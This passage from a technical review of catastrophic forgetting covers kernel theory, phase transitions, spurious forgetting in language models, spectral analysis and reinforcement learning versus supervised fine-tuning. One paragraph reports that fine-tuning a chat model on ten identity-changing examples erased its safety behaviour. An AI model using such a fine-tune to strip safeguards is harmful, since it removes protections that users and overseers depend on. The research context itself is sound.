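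They also split Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs from 200 classes, in several ways. With five tasks of two classes each, an intermediate $\gamma_0$ was again best, and width didn't reduce forgetting. With five tasks of 40 classes each, $\gamma_0=1$ was best, and past a certain point more feature learning reduced forgetting. The features changed a lot during the first task, but raising $\gamma_0$ made them change only slightly more during later tasks. The researchers call this a pretraining effect, because the first task apparently taught features that the later tasks could reuse. Wider networks also forgot less with 40 classes per task, even at $\gamma_0=1$.

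The researchers treat tasks with more classes as more similar, since their contents overlap more. But each 40-class task also had 20 times as many classes as a two-class task, and therefore far more images to learn from. The comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of a richer first task, and the word "pretraining" fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

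Finding the best $\gamma_0$ on a small network requires a sequence of tasks that resembles the real one, but practitioners may not know how similar future tasks will be.

### Where the fixed-kernel formula still applies

The basic equation of the fixed-kernel analyses remains valid when features change. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the differences between label and prediction on the old and new tasks. With half the squared error as the loss and very small training steps, the old loss changes at the rate

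$$\frac{dL_1}{dt}=-\sum_{x,x'}r_1(x)\,K_t(x,x')\,r_2(x').$$

The only difference is that the kernel $K_t$ now changes during training. If an old prediction is 0.2 too high, a new one is 1 too low and the kernel between them is 0.5, the old loss grows at a rate of 0.1. If feature learning has doubled the kernel and the errors are the same, the old loss grows at a rate of 0.2. A forecast based on the kernel at the start of the task would still give 0.1.

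For a linear network with one hidden layer and infinite width, *The Importance of Being Lazy* also calculates how quickly the fixed-kernel answer goes wrong:

$$\text{forgetting}=F^{(0)}+\gamma_0^2F^{(2)}+O(\gamma_0^3).$$

$F^{(0)}$ is the forgetting with a fixed kernel. There is no term proportional to $\gamma_0$, so the leading correction is quadratic and is 100 times smaller at $\gamma_0=0.1$ than at 1. This supports using fixed-kernel results for nearly lazy networks. It also suggests that the transition may be gradual, since a smooth quadratic looks flat near zero and steep later.

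Training with the same $\gamma_0$ can be nearly lazy on one benchmark but not on another, because dissimilar tasks change the features more. Fixed-kernel predictions are therefore least reliable for dissimilar tasks, where forgetting tends to matter most. Forgetting is lower when $\gamma_0$ is small, but a strictly fixed kernel still isn't the best choice, because learning improved a lot as $\gamma_0$ rose from near zero to 0.1.

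### Calculating forgetting from two data sets

*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2025) studies the opposite extreme, in which weights move as little as the new task allows. The theory doesn't assume random inputs or known teachers, so it can be applied to real images.

In place of gradient descent, they use a method from statistical mechanics. After task $t$, the weights $w_t$ are a random draw from a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where

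$$\beta E=\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|w_t\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on weights that fit all $P$ examples of the new task. The constant $\lambda$ determines how it is distributed among those weights. At $\lambda=0$ the previous weights have no effect, and as $\lambda\to\infty$ the learner converges to the exact fit nearest to them, as gradient descent does in linear regression.

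For a shared head, Shan and colleagues let the width go to infinity with $P$ fixed. Most of their results also assume that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so only the readout learns. Calculations that let the hidden weights move slightly gave similar forgetting.

Let $K_{ij}$ be the kernel matrix between the inputs of tasks $i$ and $j$, meaning the inner products of their features in the last hidden layer. There is a formula for this kernel at infinite width, so computing it requires no training. Now define two sets of predictions on the first task's inputs:

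$$u=K_{12}K_{22}^{-1}y_2,\qquad v=K_{12}K_{22}^{-1}K_{21}K_{11}^{-1}y_1 .$$

A model trained only on task 2 would predict $u$. To get $v$, train a model on task 1, use its predictions on task 2's inputs as labels for a second model, and apply the second model to task 1's inputs. The squared error on task 1 after learning both tasks, divided by $\|y_1\|^2$, is

$$F=\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{\|y_1\|^2}=2(\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}-\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}).$$

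This is the same as the fixed-kernel drift formula, because $u-v$ is $K_{12}K_{22}^{-1}$ times the new task's residual. If the tasks are statistically interchangeable and their label vectors have the same norm, relevant-feature similarity $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}$ is half of $(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/\|y_1\|^2$, and rule similarity $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}$ is $u\cdot v/\|y_1\|^2$. Another order parameter, $\gamma_{\mathrm{feature}}$, is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the tasks' feature subspaces and does not depend on the labels.

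With one input of length 1 per task, labels of $1$ or $-1$ and a linear kernel, the formulas give:

| Angle between inputs | Labels | $\gamma_{\mathrm{feature}}$ | $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}$ | $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | Same | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 60° | Opposite | 0.25 | 0.156 | −0.125 | 0.56 |
| 0° | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0° | Opposite | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

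Feature overlap doesn't separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones, which confirms that overlap without the residual is a poor predictor of forgetting.

To vary the order parameters, Shan and colleagues built tasks from 2,000 CIFAR-100 images each. A tenth of the images had random labels of $1$ or $-1$, and the rest were distractors labelled 0. They controlled how many images and labelled targets the tasks shared, and how many labels switched sign. Forgetting closely followed $2(\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}-\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}})$ and didn't depend on $\gamma_{\mathrm{feature}}$. The match with the formula is close to an algebraic identity, because the forgetting came from the same fixed-feature model. The lack of dependence on $\gamma_{\mathrm{feature}}$ partly reflects the design, since sharing more distractors increases the overlap without creating any conflict between labels.

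The results for longer sequences are less predictable from the formula. When every pair of tasks had the same relation, the first task's error after $t$ tasks was close to

$$F_t=F_{\max}\big(1-e^{-(t-1)/\tau}\big).$$

When tasks caused little forgetting at first, forgetting levelled off quickly if their relevant features were similar but kept growing for longer if they were dissimilar. For example, an error of 0.04 after the second task leads to a maximum of 0.10 if $\tau=2$ but 0.82 if $\tau=20$, so a test with only two tasks could miss most of the eventual forgetting.

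In this theory, increasing the number of hidden layers from one to nine reduced forgetting after two tasks on permuted and split image benchmarks, but errors then accumulated for longer. This need not conflict with the finding that deeper networks forget more, because depth here changes only a fixed kernel, whereas in ordinary training it also makes the kernel change more. When *The Importance of Being Lazy* used a scaling that keeps feature learning constant as depth grows, forgetting stayed roughly constant, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

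Shan and colleagues also trained networks with nine hidden layers on 15 fully permuted MNIST tasks. The theory's accuracy on the first task was comparable to that of networks trained with a uniform penalty on weight changes, and to that of one version of EWC. Networks trained without a penalty forgot more, so the theory describes training that keeps weights near their old values and underestimates forgetting in plain training.

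### A phase transition with separate heads

With separate heads and infinite width, the same theory predicts no forgetting at all. The network can leave its hidden weights alone and fit each task with a new head. To find out when this stops working, Shan and colleagues let the number of examples $P$ and the number of hidden units $N$ grow together, with a fixed ratio $\alpha=P/N$. They analyse two tasks and one hidden layer, with an extremely strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights ($\lambda\to\infty$) but no corresponding penalty on the new head. They find three regimes:

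- **$\alpha<1$.** The new head has more weights than there are examples, so it can fit the task without any change to the features. The network forgets nothing. The error on new data from the second task grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, as it does for linear regression near the interpolation threshold.
- **$1<\alpha<\alpha_c$.** The hidden weights have to change, but they change only in ways that don't affect the old head's output. The network still forgets nothing. However, the changes are tiny and don't reflect the new labels, so the new head needs enormous weights to fit the training data. Its error on new data diverges.
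- **$\alpha>\alpha_c$.** The features change enough to learn the second task properly, and the network forgets part of the first.

The researchers call the failure in the middle regime catastrophic anterograde interference, because earlier learning ruins later learning. Someone who measured only forgetting would consider this regime ideal.

The boundary depends on a single measure of task similarity:

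$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{\gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}^2},\qquad \gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}=\gamma_{\mathrm{feature}}+\cos(V_1,V_2)-\frac{V_1^\top P_2V_1}{\|V_1\|^2}.$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the readouts that a network would learn from each task alone, and $P_2$ is the projection onto the second task's features. Identical tasks have a $\gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}$ of 1 and no middle regime. If $\gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is zero or negative, the network stays in the middle regime for every $\alpha$ above 1. The formula treats several kernels as equal apart from their size, which is exact for linear networks but approximate for rectified linear units.

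On MNIST, shuffling 5% of the pixels for the second task gave a similarity of 0.81 and a boundary at 1.51. Shuffling 15% gave 0.56 and 3.19. With 600 examples per task, the boundary at 3.19 corresponds to about 190 hidden units. Widening the network past 190 units would eliminate forgetting of the first task, but it would ruin performance on new data from the second task until the width was well above 600.

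Gradient descent with a penalty on hidden-weight changes produced the same three regimes on permuted and split MNIST. For networks with one hidden layer, the boundary closely matched the prediction. With two hidden layers, the middle regime extended slightly beyond the predicted boundary.

The failure depends on the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha=3$, fully permuted tasks fell in the middle regime under the strongest penalty, but an intermediate $\lambda$ kept the test error on each task close to what the network would achieve by learning it alone. With the intermediate $\lambda$, the hidden features grouped both tasks' images by label, whereas under the strongest penalty they did so only for the first task.

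Inserting an intermediate data set that mixed examples from both tasks also shrank the middle regime. This helped most when the tasks were dissimilar. In trained networks, inserting more intermediate data sets increased the benefit.

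## Forgetting in large trained networks that the models leave out

A network can fail an old task while retaining most of what it learned, and experiments on language models suggest this happens often.

### Lost answers and lost knowledge

Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning (further training of a trained model) biases how a language model infers the task from a prompt but leaves the old ability intact, so a different prompt can bring it back. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in larger models and ordinary language tasks. They collected questions that a model answered correctly before later training and wrongly afterwards. For each question, they used an automatic search to find a meaningless string to add to the prompt, and about 90% or more of the sampled answers became correct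 again. But the search optimized the string to produce the right answer or the opening of a correct explanation. Many of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the same search might also succeed on a model that had never learned the tasks.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. The next task added 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the model still held the old facts, they fine-tuned copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken early in the new task, and to 96% for copies taken at the end. The two halves did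 not overlap, so this retraining could restore the model's way of answering but could not teach it the facts being tested.

They call this spurious forgetting, and report it in safety training too. Fine-tuning LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed its stated identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The safety result is weaker evidence, because refusing is simple enough that ten examples might teach it from scratch.

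A theory that equates forgetting with a change in outputs can't distinguish lost knowledge from lost access to it. Suppose a network computes a hidden value $z$ and outputs $rz$. After the old task, $r=1$, and $z$ is 1 for one old input and $-1$ for another. New training could set $r$ to 0 and leave $z$ unchanged, or keep $r$ at 1 and set $z$ to 0 for both inputs. Both outputs are 0 either way, so drift, loss and accuracy are identical. In the first case, retraining $r$ on one old example restores both answers. In the second, $z$ is the same for both inputs, so no value of $r$ can give them different outputs.

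Switching to the loss that language models use doesn't help. Störk shows that if the network has fitted the old task, the rise in cross-entropy loss is exactly the average KL divergence between its old and new predictions, where

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

This measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends only on the outputs.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple model in which knowledge survives unused. A model produces old kinds of output with probability $\beta$ and new kinds with probability $1-\beta$, and the two kinds never overlap. If the training data contain only new outputs, the loss is

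$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,q_n),$$

where $p_n$ is the distribution of the new data and $q_n$ is the model's version of it. The model's distribution over old outputs doesn't appear in this loss, so training leaves it untouched. But training also pushes $\beta$ towards zero, so the model stops producing old outputs.

Remedies based on weight importance or gradient directions barely reduced forgetting in the biography experiment. Among runs that learned the new task almost perfectly, final accuracy on the old questions was 11% with plain training, 13% with EWC and 13% with the best gradient projection. Freezing the lowest layers raised it to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. The projection blocked only the average direction in which early training had undone the old task, so it was not OGD. That direction varied a lot between runs, with an average cosine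 similarity of 0.4. The benefit of freezing low layers contrasts with Ramasesh and colleagues' image networks, where most of the damage was near the output.

### A collapse that reverses without old data

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that partly recovered its recall of old facts while training only on new ones. The model first learned two sets of biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. It then trained on biographies of new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A declined slowly without first collapsing.

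To explain the collapse, the researchers use a small network that looks up facts. Each fact has an input vector, its key:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

All keys share the direction $\mu$, and $e_i$ is specific to one fact. The network computes a hidden state $h_i=W_1k_i$, rescales it to a fixed length and reads out an answer. Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its hidden state. With $n$ new facts and very small training steps, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

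$$\dot h_a=-\frac1n\sum_b(k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta ,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the $\delta_b$. As in the kernel models, interference is a similarity multiplied by an error. Here the similarity is about $\alpha$ for every pair of facts, so all the old hidden states move together, towards the answers on B's list. The differences between them survive.

The rescaling step causes the recovery. Suppose the part of a hidden state specific to its fact has size 1, and the common shift has size 3 at right angles to it. Rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 0.32. This helps the new facts at first, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, shrinking them does harm, so training reduces the shift. If the shift falls to 0.5, the specific part rises to 0.89. In a fixed-kernel model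 with squared error and equal similarity between all facts, the shift would instead grow to a limit and stay there. The researchers' network also failed to recover when they removed the rescaling.

They then tested the explanation in the language model by subtracting the average change in output scores across old facts of the same type. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The full pattern of drift can therefore contain evidence of lost access that a single number doesn't show, although a shared change in outputs doesn't prove that the hidden differences survive.

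OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, showed the same collapse and recovery when it learned facts about invented people with randomly assigned answers. When it learned the makers of real products, its recall of old facts collapsed and did not recover. The researchers think this happened because a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift remains useful. The two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested no other pretrained model.

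In both cases, removing the largest singular component from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest component also reduced recall of the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were compared at equal accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts.

### Faded features and misaligned readouts

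If the features are frozen, all forgetting has to occur in the readout. Masip and colleagues tested whether a mismatched readout was the main problem in a Vision Transformer, an image network, trained on the five two-class tasks of Split CIFAR-10 with separate heads. They identified features with a crosscoder, which describes the activations of several networks using one shared list of features. Feature $i$ has a vector $\phi_i$, whose direction and length show how a layer encodes it. Its allocated capacity is

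$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. Suppose a layer has two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The first has a capacity of 0.74. If its vector shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41, because the other feature's interference is now larger relative to the first feature's own strength.

In the experiment, the overlap between the directions of important features hardly changed, but the features' vectors grew shorter, or faded, during later tasks. Masip and colleagues then built new heads for the old tasks from the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the old heads had merely become misaligned, the new ones should have restored accuracy. They did so for the first task but helped only slightly on the others, and the researchers conclude that fading caused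 most of the accuracy loss.

A faded feature may still be recoverable. A head trained on old examples could amplify it and learn to cancel interference, which the heads that Masip and colleagues constructed could not do. A classifier that Ramasesh and colleagues trained recovered most of the lost accuracy in a ResNet. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also found that capacity increased in the earlier layers they examined, which a model with frozen features can't represent.

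### Interference in a few directions of the weights

In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) looked for interference in the weight matrices. The singular values of a large random matrix lie within a predictable band, called the bulk. Training pushes some singular values outside the bulk, and the researchers call the corresponding directions the spectral edge. They trained three networks on four tasks each: a small network on robot-arm skills, ResNet-18 on groups of 25 CIFAR-100 classes, and GPT-2 on English, mathematics, code and German.

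Undoing a task's edge-related weight changes hurt performance on that task more than undoing its changes in an equal number of bulk directions. Undoing the edge-related changes also reduced the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. New tasks tended to change the same directions that old tasks had used. In one ResNet layer, the parts of the matrix involving large-singular-value edge directions contained 11% of the entries but accounted for 39% of the squared weight change. Before training on the next task began, its inputs already pointed strongly along these directions, which helps explain why gradients from different tasks overlap.

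Blocking changes along the edge reduced forgetting in ResNet-18 from 54% to 28% of the original improvement in loss. Blocking an equal number of bulk directions reduced it only to 51%. New tasks reached almost the same loss as in ordinary training. Forgetting fell by about a third in the robot network but only about a tenth in GPT-2, so most of the damage in GPT-2 came through other directions. In a pretrained GPT-2, the same method reduced the rise in loss on general web text from 0.31 to 0.24, but it did not reduce forgetting of earlier fine-tuning tasks.

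Hidekel and Raviv also found that a few directions matter most, but their directions are patterns of change across old outputs. Outputs can change in only a few directions even when the weight change affects all directions equally. For example, adding 0.1 to every diagonal entry of a square weight matrix changes the mapping equally in every direction, but if all the old inputs lie along one line, their outputs move only along that line. Conversely, a weight change confined to one singular direction causes no drift in a layer's outputs if the old inputs are perpendicular to it. Predicting drift from the spectral edge therefore also requires information about the old inputs. The component that Palit and colleagues removed differs from this edge because it comes from the singular values of the update, whereas Kallel and colleagues define the edge from the weights.

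### Two representations of the same function

Two networks can give identical outputs and have different gradients, so they can forget differently. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that compute $|x|$. They built one by hand from the identity $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. This network represents the symmetry once and can change the slope on both sides with a single weight. They call such a representation unified and factored. The others learned $|x|$ by ordinary training.

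The researchers then trained each network only on $x\ge0$, moving the slope gradually from 1 to 0.25 and back, 20 times. Afterwards, they measured the error on the original function for $x<0$. The hand-built network forgot much less than the ordinary networks. It lost this advantage when the slope changed in one jump, and it forgot more than the ordinary networks when the new target was a sawtooth.

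Drift partway through a cycle would misrepresent what this test measures. If the hand-built network changes only its slope weight, its output at $x=-1$ falls from 1 to 0.25 and later returns to 1. A measurement at the halfway point would count this drift of 0.75 as forgetting, although the network has kept the symmetry and can restore the old function without training on that side.

A model linear in its weights would forget nothing in this test under plain gradient descent. Every update is a combination of the training examples' gradients, so exactly restoring the outputs on those examples also restores the weights. The accumulated damage must have come from something the linear model leaves out. Changing features are one possibility, and unfinished training or the Adam optimiser could also contribute.

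Lehman and Stanley found similar results with networks that draw pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred these networks by selecting images they liked. Training the bred networks on part of a picture, such as a skull's opening mouth, damaged the rest of the picture less than it did in networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. Adding spare units to the bred networks increased forgetting. This doesn't contradict the cases where wider networks forget less, because those networks were widened before their first task.

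The bred networks are unusual in other ways, but another experiment supports the role of representation. An ordinary network later forgot 47% less if an added loss encouraged left-right symmetry while it learned a butterfly, and forgot more if the loss encouraged the wrong symmetry. All these networks were small, and there is no general method for finding the right factors in a large language model.

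### Predicting forgetting from outputs on the new task

The choice of training method also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed answers from an outside source. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter language model learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a robot model. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better.

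To find out why, they trained a small network to classify clothing images and to label digits as odd or even, then fine-tuned it only on the digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. The table shows how well a quadratic function of each quantity predicted forgetting of the clothing task. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit.

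| Change during fine-tuning | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original), on new-task inputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Squared change in hidden activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The best predictor needed no old data. The Fisher-scaled distance, which resembles EWC's penalty, did much worse even though it used old inputs. This result is evidence against using such a distance to predict forgetting, but not against a full quadratic approximation.

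Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which perfectly accurate labels would change the output distribution least. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language model, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the penalty for wrong ones.

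Their theorem explains why training on a model's own answers helps. Suppose the original model gives an even digit the label 4 with probability 0.4, 8 with probability 0.1, and odd labels with probability 0.5. Discarding the wrong answers leaves probabilities of 0.8 for 4 and 0.2 for 8, and $\mathrm{KL}(\text{fine-tuned}\,\|\,\text{original})$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Supervised training that always uses the label 8 gives $\log 10$, or 2.30. Under the theorem's assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the accurate distribution that minimizes this divergence. However, the best predictor in the table is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{fine-tuned})$, which becomes infinite if fine-tuning removes all probability from an answer the original model sometimes gave. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain the measured relationship.

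The kernel models suggest that this predictor, which is measured on the new task, should fail when it is used to compare how vulnerable different old tasks are. In the earlier example with one input per task, the same change in the new output causes three times as much squared drift on the old task when the inputs are 30° apart as when they are 60° apart, and none at 90°. The predictor can still be used to rank training methods for a single pair of tasks.

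Results on language models are consistent with this limit. Shenfeld and colleagues found a lower $R^2$ of 0.71 on these models, which they attribute to noisy estimates. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and data sets, or an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a straight line. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one data set but often negative on another, though each comparison had only six points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that larger divergence went with worse performance on old tasks under evolutionary training, which doesn't use gradients. It found no such association under a reinforcement learning method with an explicit KL penalty.
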